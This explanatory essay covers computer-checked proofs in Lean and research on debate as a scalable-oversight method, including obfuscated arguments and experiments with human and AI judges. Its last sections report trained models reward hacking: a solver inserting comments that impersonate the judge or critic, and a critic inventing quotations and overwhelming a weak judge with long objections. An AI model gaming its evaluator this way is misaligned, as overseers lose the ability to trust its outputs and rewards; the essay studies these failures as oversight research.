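| (x + y) + z = x + (y + z) | 6 | 1 |
| 0 + x = x | 3 | 1 |
| S(x) + y = S(x + y) | 5 | 1 |
| x + y = y + x | 5 | 1 |
| (m + m) + (n + n) = (m + n) + (m + n) | 5 | 0 |
| Total | 24 | 4 |

One line has become 28 steps, and a full formal proof is even longer because it also records where in the expression each replacement happens. A person would probably find the long version harder to check than the short one. The kernel avoids this difficulty because it checks each step separately.

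Most of the expansion happens only once, because 23 of the 28 steps prove general laws that later proofs can cite. Hales reports that Mathlib, Lean's shared library, contains nearly 300,000 theorems. Large proofs still take a lot of work. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 work-years and 500,000 lines. AI has since taken over much of this work. In 2026, Anthropic's system wrote 13 million lines in 11 days to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem.

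### A conjecture about walking along edges

A polytope is a solid with flat sides, called facets, in any number of dimensions. Its diameter is the largest number of edges needed to get from one corner to another by the shortest route. A cube, for example, has 6 facets, 3 dimensions and a diameter of 3. Hirsch asked whether the diameter of a polytope with n facets in d dimensions is always at most n − d, as it is for the cube. Francisco Santos found a counterexample in 2010, but its diameter was only 5 percent over the limit. The weaker polynomial Hirsch conjecture held that some polynomial in n and d, perhaps n²d, is always at least as large as the diameter.

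In 2010, the mathematician Gil Kalai ran an open online collaboration that tried and failed to settle the polynomial Hirsch conjecture. *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* (Kalai, 2026) reports that OpenAI released an AI-written disproof on 24 November 2026 and that the proof passed Lean's check. Experts now have to figure out how the proof works, and one of them, Jesus De Loera, is planning an online seminar to do this.

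The optimization researcher Sophie Huiberts accepted the disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture without looking at the proof, because it came with a Lean certificate. She could still explain its consequences in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* The simplex method, a standard way to solve optimization problems, traditionally moves from corner to corner along the edges of a polytope. The disproof implies that no version that moves only in this way can be guaranteed to finish in polynomial time. Practical software also uses other tricks, including small shifts of the constraints. Huiberts and colleagues had already shown that such shifts allow a polynomial running time, so it now follows that the shifts provably help.

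The polytopes in the disproof are far too big to inspect. Huiberts cites an AI system's estimate that the smallest has 10^(10^19) dimensions, a number with ten billion billion zeros. *A Formal Disproof of the Hirsch Conjecture* (Allamigeon, Canu and Strub, 2023) used a proof assistant to compute the network of corners and edges for a much smaller counterexample of Santos's kind and measure its diameter. Nobody could do that here, so the proof has to establish the diameter by general reasoning.

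### Which theorem did OpenAI prove?

Yang–Mills theory describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. "Pure" Yang–Mills theory leaves out matter such as quarks. In autumn 2026, OpenAI produced a computer-checked proof that the pure quantum theory exists as a well-defined mathematical object in four dimensions. This is half of a famous prize problem, which also requires a proof that the theory has a "mass gap".

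A committee of five outside experts, chaired by the physicist David Gross, reviewed the proof. In early November, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that their task was to make sure that the definitions and problem statements matched the standard ones in physics and mathematics. Three weeks later, Douglas and colleagues reported that the formal theorem OpenAI had offered was at first "a bit too weak" to show that the theory it constructed was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, the submission passed them, and the committee accepted the result. The committee also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work on which the construction rests, and a kernel could not have found either fault.

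The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, needed much less of this work. Levent Alpöge released it on 20 November 2026 as a Lean library of 17 million lines, and the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day. Mathlib already had an expert-vetted statement of the hypothesis, so, as Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Lean-Community bestätigt den Riemann-Beweis*, Alpöge could not have worded it to suit the proof. The time experts need seems to depend more on the statement than on the length of the proof.

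### Reading the statement

In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard shows how a theorem can be misstated in Lean. Fermat's Last Theorem is that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when all four are positive whole numbers and n is at least 3. Buzzard gives a two-line Lean version that looks right but allows any natural numbers, which in Lean include zero. Since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, this version is false. Lean still accepts it as a well-formed statement, though it would reject any supposed proof.

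A mistake that makes the statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. If the Lean version required *a* to be greater than 0 and less than 1, no natural number would qualify. The statement would then be true only because it applied to no numbers, and the kernel would accept a very short proof of it.

Some statements are too long to check at a glance. Buzzard describes a formal version of the Hodge conjecture, a problem in geometry, that depends on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib. A formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the building blocks of symmetry, relies on about 5,600 lines containing the relevant definitions. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the 26 exceptional simple groups. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that the system proved it, presumably because a wrong definition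 would probably have made the theorem false.

The code may also prove something other than the paper's main result. OpenAI released Lean code with 290 papers in October 2026, and Buzzard found that in about 38 cases, or 13 percent, the code did not state the main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise. Still, a reader can't conclude that a paper's main theorem is true just because the paper has Lean code.

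Formal checking is still valuable. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes how mathematicians rely on people they know and journals they trust because they can't check every result they need. Three papers in OpenAI's release, none of which had Lean code, turned out to have a sign error. A kernel is very good at catching that kind of mistake.

### What the proof rests on

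A formal proof can depend on axioms, which are statements it assumes without proof. If an author added the desired theorem as an axiom, the kernel would accept the theorem without further proof. Lean can list the axioms behind any theorem. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, found that Alpöge's proof depends only on the three standard ones.

A tool called Comparator automates part of the inspection. A trusted person writes the theorem's statement beforehand, and the tool compares it with what the submitted code proves. According to its documentation on Reservoir, an index of Lean software, a theorem that passes matches the trusted statement, uses only permitted axioms and is accepted by the kernel. This guarantee depends on the kernel being correct. Lean's manual recommends the tool for high-risk cases and says that it checks the exported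 proof where malicious code in the submission can't interfere.

Kernels can have faults too, and Buzzard mentions one in Lean's kernel that undermined its guarantee of accepting only valid proofs. Checking a proof with several independent kernels reduces the risk, because a false proof would have to exploit a flaw in each of them. Several kernels accepted the Riemann proof, including nanoda, which took less than 28 minutes. Two others have formal proofs, relative to set theory, that they cannot accept a false proof.

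### Why a valid proof may explain nothing

There are at least two ways to prove that n² + n is even for every natural number n below 1,000. One proof calculates all 1,000 cases. Another rewrites n² + n as n(n + 1), which is even because one of two neighboring numbers must be even. The kernel would accept both, but only the second shows why the claim is true and that the limit of 1,000 is unnecessary. Someone who knew only that the kernel had accepted a proof could not tell which kind it was.

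The kernel's verdict therefore leaves out the information a mathematician would need to extend the result. Cornelißen writes that nobody has yet understood the Riemann proof, even though its correctness is settled. The Lean and Mathlib communities look forward to work that explains its new ideas. This case clearly shows how a judge's success differs from a learner's, because the verdict is certain but the judge has learned only that the proof is correct.

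That fact is enough for some purposes, as it was for Huiberts, but working on a problem can teach things that its answer doesn't. In 2016 Henry Yuen proved a weaker form of a theorem in quantum information theory that OpenAI's AI proved ten years later. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen presumes the new proof is correct, partly because it reportedly has a Lean formalization. Yuen also recalls learning a lot of mathematics from the problem as a graduate student.

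### Arguments without agreed rules

A kernel works because everyone accepts its rules before the argument begins. Most arguments about policy or medicine have no such rules. If a drug helped patients under 60 in a trial, no rule of logic determines how much it will help an 80-year-old. Doctors must weigh what they know about age, the disease and the drug, and they can disagree without either side making an invalid inference.

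Adding premises can always make such an argument valid. For example, one could argue that every AI system that passes a certain test has good intentions, that this system passed, and that it therefore has good intentions. A kernel would accept the inference, but anyone who doubted the conclusion would now doubt the first premise. Formalizing the argument is useful because it can show where people disagree, but it can't settle the disagreement.

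Researchers have tried to check single steps of ordinary-language reasoning where the rules are clear. In Usmanova, Gao and colleagues' *SymStep* (2026), a language model solves logic puzzles, like working out which pet each person owns. It makes one claim at a time in a fixed format, such as "Alice, pet, Cat". A conventional program keeps a grid of the remaining possibilities, rejects any claim that contradicts the grid, and fills in what follows from each accepted claim. A second version also gives hints by pointing to the open question with the fewest possible answers.

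This is a weaker check than a kernel's. If the clues rule out only the dog for Alice, she could have the cat or the fish. The program would accept "Alice has the cat" because it contradicts nothing so far, although it doesn't follow from the clues.

The main test used only 14 puzzles, all written by the researchers. Claude Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, solved none with ordinary step-by-step reasoning, 12 with the checker, and all 14 with the checker and hints. The zero looks suspiciously low, since four of the puzzles were easy. Usmanova and colleagues acknowledge that their baseline figures for a second model need redoing because the software misread that model's answers, and a similar fault could have affected Haiku's baseline.

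Checking also seems to have mattered less than the hints. In repeated runs, the model solved every puzzle with hints alone and 72 percent with checking alone. With hints showing where to look next, it rarely made a wrong deduction. The full evaluation covered 84 problems, and the version with hints did not do better on every type. On eight arithmetic word problems, ordinary reasoning was already right every time. On six scheduling puzzles, the version with hints solved four and the version without them solved five.

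## Debate: reducing an argument to the step in dispute

A person judging a long argument in ordinary language can't check every step the way a proof kernel does. In a debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides before a judge, who may need to check only the step they disagree on. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed this in *AI safety via debate* (2018) as a way to train systems whose work people can't evaluate directly.

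### How a dispute shrinks

Both systems see the question and state their answers. They take turns making short statements, and the judge then picks a winner. Only one side can win, so training rewards each system for exposing the other's mistakes. The proposal assumes that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

In a debate, two AI systems narrow their dispute until it reaches what OpenAI described as "a claim that is simple enough for direct judging". Suppose the question is where to go on vacation. One system answers Alaska and the other Bali, which sounds warmer. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that the express service takes only two weeks. If the first has no answer, the judge can settle the debate by checking how long the express service takes. The systems never discuss beaches or average temperatures. A system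 that changes its answer during the debate, for example to Hawaii, loses, so the debate follows a single line of argument.

Irving and colleagues also apply the idea to counting prime numbers, where the size of the final step is easier to see. Suppose one system, the proposer, answers that there are 19 primes from 1 to 64, wrongly including 57. The correct number is 18. In each round, the proposer gives a count for each half of the disputed range, and the opponent picks the half with the wrong count.

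| Disputed range | Proposer's total | Lower half | Upper half | Opponent disputes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–64 | 19 | 11 | 8 | 33–64 |
| 33–64 | 8 | 4 | 4 | 49–64 |
| 49–64 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 57–64 |
| 57–64 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 57–60 |
| 57–60 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 57–58 |
| 57–58 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 57 |

The judge checks that each pair of counts adds up to the disputed total, and then that 57 is 3 × 19. A range of 64 numbers takes six rounds. Doubling the range adds one round, so a range of about a million numbers takes 20. If the proposer's counts are all correct, the opponent can't successfully dispute any of them.

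Because the number of checks grows slowly, a longer argument gives the judge few extra chances to make a mistake, but the opponent has to choose correctly in every round. An opponent that picks the wrong half 10 percent of the time in each round would follow an error through all 20 rounds only 12 percent of the time.

Irving and colleagues argue that debaters can rearrange long chains of reasoning in the same way. The proposer states the conclusion of the first half of the chain, and the opponent chooses which half to examine. In a simulation, for example, the proposer gives the result at the midpoint, and the debaters keep halving the disputed part until it is a single step. This doesn't work if the simulation involves chance, or if the midpoint is too complicated to state.

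In theory, debate greatly extends what a weak judge can decide. Let H be the judge's check. A judge who checks one system's answers can settle questions of the form "is there an x that H accepts?" A debate with one statement from each side can settle whether there is an x that H accepts whatever reply y the opponent gives. With more turns, the question becomes:

is there an x₁ such that for every y₁ there is an x₂ such that for every y₂ … H accepts?

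If H is fast and both sides play perfectly, debates of manageable length can settle every problem in the class PSPACE. These are the problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if it needs an astronomical amount of time. Irving and colleagues call this only an analogy, because they don't expect trained systems to reach that limit.

In the one experiment in Irving and colleagues' paper, the judge was a program that identifies handwritten digits from a few pixels. It was right 59.4 percent of the time with six pixels, and 88.9 percent when two competing agents chose which six to reveal. The agents could not misreport a pixel. Irving and colleagues note that debate needs evidence of this kind, since two systems can't usefully argue about, for example, how a coin landed if nobody shows the coin.

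### How little the judge has to read

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, calculated how much of a debate a judge must inspect, a quantity they call debate query complexity. They describe the question as a calculation on a circuit, a network of gates that each combine two bits into one. If a circuit with s gates computes the yes-or-no answer, the judge has to read at most

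log₂(s) + 3 bits

The proposer writes down the value of every gate. The opponent then either accepts the result or names a gate whose value doesn't follow from its inputs. Naming one gate out of s takes log₂(s) bits. The judge reads those bits, then reads three more for the values of the gate and its two inputs, and checks whether the gate's value follows from its inputs. For a million gates, log₂(s) is just under 20, so the judge reads about 23 bits.

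The judge relies on the opponent to locate the error. If one gate in a million had a false value, a judge who checked 23 gates at random would find it only about once in 43,000 attempts. In the debate, the judge checks only one step, which is as small as it could be, much like a single inference in a formal proof.

The result assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power and that everyone knows the circuit. The proposer must write out all one million values, even though the judge reads very few of them, and the judge must read those few without error. Most arguments also don't come as circuits, so someone would first have to turn them into steps with fixed rules, and the theorem doesn't show which arguments allow this.

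For a problem with a million input bits whose answer depends on all of them, the minimum the judge must read is 20 bits. The upper limit grows with the circuit, but even with a trillion gates it is only 43 bits. Choosing at random which bits to read could save the judge at most a few of them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues are therefore too generous when they write in their conclusion that a problem of this size needs only about 20 queries, however complex it is.

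Bits are also a poor measure of human effort. A person may need an hour of background to understand a single disputed sentence. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether debates between real language models need as few queries, and whether the result still holds when the debaters have limited computing power.

### When nobody can find the false part

The limit on computing power matters because an opponent can only point out an error it can find. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) first describes a debate that goes well. One system, the proposer, writes a large change to a program, and the opponent objects that a certain function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The proposer traces the function line by line. The opponent then disputes a line that calls a software library, and the proposer cites the library's documentation.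 The opponent replies that the live system runs a different version. A person can now look up the version number without reading the program.

In this example, the opponent knew where the fault was. In an obfuscated argument, the author has split the argument into parts so that at least one is false, but no participant can feasibly find which. Suppose such an argument has a thousand parts, one of them false, and the opponent knows from other evidence that the conclusion is wrong. If the opponent has to name the false part, it can only guess and will lose 999 times out of a thousand.

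The judge can't correct for this by rejecting every argument in which the opponent finds no fault, because that would reject all the sound arguments too. Making the parts shorter doesn't help either, because a short step can still be far too large to check. Checking the claim "This 600-digit number has no factor with fewer than 200 digits", for example, could take more computing power than anyone has.

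Brown-Cohen and colleagues report that such arguments appeared unprompted in earlier experiments that the researcher Beth Barnes described in 2020. One earlier solution required the proposer to write out the whole argument in a form people could judge. For the program, that would mean documenting how and why every piece of the code works. The opponent could then find a fault with reasonable effort, but the debate would lose the advantage of examining only the part in dispute.

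### Probabilities in place of a flaw

Brown-Cohen and colleagues' solution is prover-estimator debate, in which one system, the prover, splits a claim into parts, and the other, the estimator, gives each part a probability of being true. The prover must then pick a part and argue that its probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that part. The prover's opponent no longer has to find the false part.

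In the example with a thousand parts, the estimator could give each part a probability of 99.9 percent. The prover can't show that any one of these estimates is unreasonable, because it doesn't know which part is false either. But together, the estimates allow for one false part, which is enough to reject the conclusion.

Under the guarantee, an honest prover can win against any estimator if it can split the claim into parts it can solve and the split is stable. A split is stable if small changes in the parts' probabilities have little effect on whether the conclusion holds. An honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover even if the split is unstable, using about as much computation as the prover.

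In protecting the judge from false arguments, the procedure therefore also rejects some true ones. An argument that needs all of its thousand parts is unstable, because lowering each part's probability from 100 to 99.9 percent could make the conclusion false. The estimator can defeat such an argument even when every part is true. But the prover needs only one stable argument for its claim. For the program, it could supply many tests that are convincing together, even if none is conclusive alone.

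The guarantee also requires a proof of the right answer, whether yes or no, that a checker can verify in reasonable time with the help of human judgments. The theory assumes those judgments are correct. The estimator succeeds on average over many questions, so it can lose on some of them, and its winning strategy depends on what the prover does. The current version of the theorem, from July 2026, replaces an earlier one that contained an error caused by its definition of stability.

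*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) improves on this for the same class of problems. In its procedure, the opponent either shows that the split is too sensitive to errors in its parts or chooses a part to continue on. Honest play is then each side's best strategy whatever the other does, and this guarantee holds for every individual question.

Their example is a claim that counts as true if most papers in a field support it. Suppose the proposer answers that two thirds of the papers do, when in fact no more than half do. The proposer must then have misdescribed at least a sixth of all the papers. If the opponent picks at random from the papers that supposedly support the claim, its chance of finding a misdescribed one is at least

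(1/6) ÷ (2/3) = 1/4

If the proposer instead answers that 50 of 99 papers support the claim, one misdescribed paper would reverse the majority, and the opponent might have to check all 50. The opponent can object that this split is too sensitive, and the proposer then loses even if the count is right.

Li and colleagues measure this sensitivity by a number ρ, which is 4 in the first case and 50 in the second. If the debate goes down d levels, one random path reaches a false part with probability at least 1/ρᵈ. With ρ = 4 and three levels, that is 1 in 64, so about 190 attempts give a 95 percent chance of finding a false part. Checking all 99 parts at every level would mean examining 970,299 final parts. But if a conclusion needs all of its parts, ρ equals the number of parts, and the opponent has no faster way to search. Li and colleagues prove that no procedure can do substantially better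 if it can get human judgments only as answers to individual questions.

In both procedures, the judge still rules on one final part. That part has to be small, and the opponent also has to be able to find a false part or show that too much depends on each one. A long deduction is the hardest case because every step is necessary.

### People and models reading whole debates

In experiments, judges have had to assess much more than one disputed step. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, recruited 507 people to judge statements about ten scientific and technological developments that few people know well. One statement was about whether American policy in the 1970s had limited an existing market for supersonic flight. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 defended a true statement and another defended a false one, each in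 three turns of up to 100 words. Participants chose between the statements before and after reading the debate.

Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. For comparison, the researchers tested consultancy, in which a single AI system argues for one answer before a judge. Accuracy there went from 51.3 to 48.8 percent, which could easily be due to chance.

Debate helped people correct their first answers, but their final score of 57.6 percent was not high, since guessing gives 50. The percentages imply that about 92 people took part in this condition, so the final score has a margin of error of about 10 points. Debate readers finished about nine points ahead of consultancy readers, with a margin of error of about 15. The debate group had also started ten points lower, which left it more room to improve. Combining several readers' votes and giving more weight to confident ones raised group accuracy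 from 45.8 to 65.3 percent.

Results for AI judges varied by model. Among models not told to hold a particular belief, GPT-5.2 improved from 85 to 90 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85 to 79 percent, though this drop was not statistically reliable. Gemma 3 4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72 to 48 percent, so it did no better than guessing after reading both sides. The paper's title is a little too sweeping, though most of the AI judges gained little or nothing. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies facts the judge doesn't have, and the larger models probably knew many of these facts already.

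All these judges read up to 600 words of argument and then ruled on the whole question. The debaters did not have to narrow their dispute, and the questions seldom involved a long chain of reasoning. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that the questions were difficult because they required specialised knowledge rather than many steps.

### Models that look for the crux together

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, asked models to narrow their disagreements. They used 620 difficult multiple-choice questions on which two strong models disagreed and one was right. In the debate condition, each model defended its answer for five turns. In the other condition, the models worked together to find the crux of their disagreement, meaning the premise, inference or smaller question on which they differed. Each model could then keep its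 answer or adopt the other's. A weaker model read the discussion and chose an answer.

| Basis for the verdict | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 19.6% |
| A debate | 49.2% |
| Separate explanations from both models | 57.0% |
| A joint search for the crux | 62.1% |
| Always accepting the stronger model's answer | 64.6% |

The joint search beat debate by 12.9 points on average. The largest difference, 27.5 points, came on a set of science questions with Gemma 3 4B as the judge. For one pair of strong models, Jiang and colleagues also compared judges at three levels of ability. The joint search beat debate by 6.3 points with the weakest judges but trailed it by about three points with the others.

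The judges rarely had to rule on a crux, so these results give less support than they seem to for the idea that weak judges benefit from a smaller step. The two strong models reached agreement in at least 96 percent of cases. When GPT-4o mini was the judge, it accepted their shared answer in 605 of 607 cases and had to settle a remaining disagreement in only 12 others. The search for a crux helped the strong models correct each other, and the judge mostly approved the result, which is also why the judge's ability hardly mattered.

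A judge who always trusted the stronger model would have done slightly better than the joint search, but the judge may not know which model is stronger. Jiang and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with questions chosen so that each model was right about half the time. The joint search averaged 58.8 percent across the twelve combinations of models and question sets, compared with 42.4 percent for debate. The discussion itself must have helped the models find the right answer.

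The joint search could also lead the models to agree on a wrong answer. On the hardest question set, the joint search by GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 gave judges the right answer only about 35 percent of the time in the balanced test. When the models agree, a judge loses the warning that an open dispute would provide. Jiang and colleagues assume that the models reason reliably and follow instructions, and they argue that dishonest models would defeat debate as well. But Irving and colleagues designed debate for systems that might be dishonest, so the comparison leaves out the case debate is meant for.

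### One objection before the verdict

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (May 2026), Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal tested debate as a source of training labels. A strong model wrote a computer program or solved a visual logic puzzle. In debate, a second copy of the model, the critic, agreed or disagreed with the answer, and a weaker model then judged whether the answer was right. In consultancy, the judge heard only from the model that had produced the answer.

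The table shows how much debate changed the judge's macro-F1 score, in points, compared with consultancy. The last two columns show how often the judge did its own checking when it reached a correct verdict.

| Strong model | Judge | Change in score | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
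| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

Debate helped in three of the five pairings. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge tested the critic's objection for itself. In the other two, the critic had no clear advantage, and the judge often just repeated what the critic had said. Five pairings are too few to separate the effects of these two conditions. The gain for the larger Qwen pair fell to 7.3 points when the researchers gave the judge a simpler prompt.

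The judge saw the whole answer, but a good objection gave it something small to check. The critic might supply an input for which a program produces the wrong output, or point to a place in a puzzle where the proposed rule doesn't fit. The judge can check either without working through the whole solution, so such an objection is close to the first move in Irving and colleagues' procedure.

Further rounds rarely changed the verdict. In the three pairings where debate helped, judges who saw only the critic's opening statement agreed with judges who saw the full debate in 94 to 99 percent of cases. This is weak evidence against narrowing a dispute further, because the later speeches were ordinary rebuttals and did not have to go deeper into the disputed part. A single failing input can also prove a program wrong, which leaves little to narrow.

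### Debate during training

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (August 2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues went on to train a model through debate. A Gemini model learned both to solve mathematics problems and to criticise solutions. A weaker Gemini model, which stayed fixed, acted as judge, and its verdicts determined the reward. Reward hacking here means learning to exploit the judge's mistakes.

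Without a critic, the solver did learn to do this. By 60 percent of the way through training, almost all its solutions contained comments that impersonated the judge or the critic. Accuracy peaked at 72.6 percent and then declined. With a critic, it peaked at 74.7 percent and stayed near that level. Training on known correct answers, which debate is meant to make unnecessary, reached 77.3 percent.

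Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than fifty words. A critic still helped, and so did a rebuttal from the solver, which had made no difference with the normal judge. A weaker judge may therefore need a longer exchange. The rebuttal added another round of argument but did not make the steps in the solution smaller.

The critic did not learn to identify the disputed step honestly. One version of its instructions told it to confirm correct solutions, but it received more reward when the solver lost, and by late in training it rarely conceded. With the weakened judge, it invented quotations from the solution. Without a word limit, it won almost every debate by writing long objections that convinced the judge. Kenton and colleagues had to limit objections to 150 words or fewer, which also left the critic less room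 to explain subtle errors.

In a separate test, the researchers rewarded a critic for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. The critic learned to do this only slowly, although another critic learned fairly well to tell right solutions from wrong ones. Being able to identify a wrong solution is evidently not enough to convince a weaker judge that it is wrong.

The judge also had to rule on the solver's final answer, a much larger task than ruling on the disputed step. If the critic shows that one line is wrong, the final answer could still be right, and the judge may have to solve the problem to find out. Kenton and colleagues say this removes some of debate's theoretical advantage.

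Kenton and colleagues also changed the size of the steps directly, in a test without a critic. The solver had to write numbered steps of limited length, so that the judge could check small, easy pieces. Accuracy peaked lower than in ordinary training without a critic and then fell faster. They suspect that the format distracted the solver from the mathematics, but they did not examine the solutions in detail.

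The judge still gave one verdict on the whole solution, and the solver chose where each step ended. Solvers trained against step scorers had used the same freedom to avoid close checking. The test is a reason not to rely on the system being checked to write short steps, but it doesn't show what happens when an opponent chooses a step and the judge rules only on that step.
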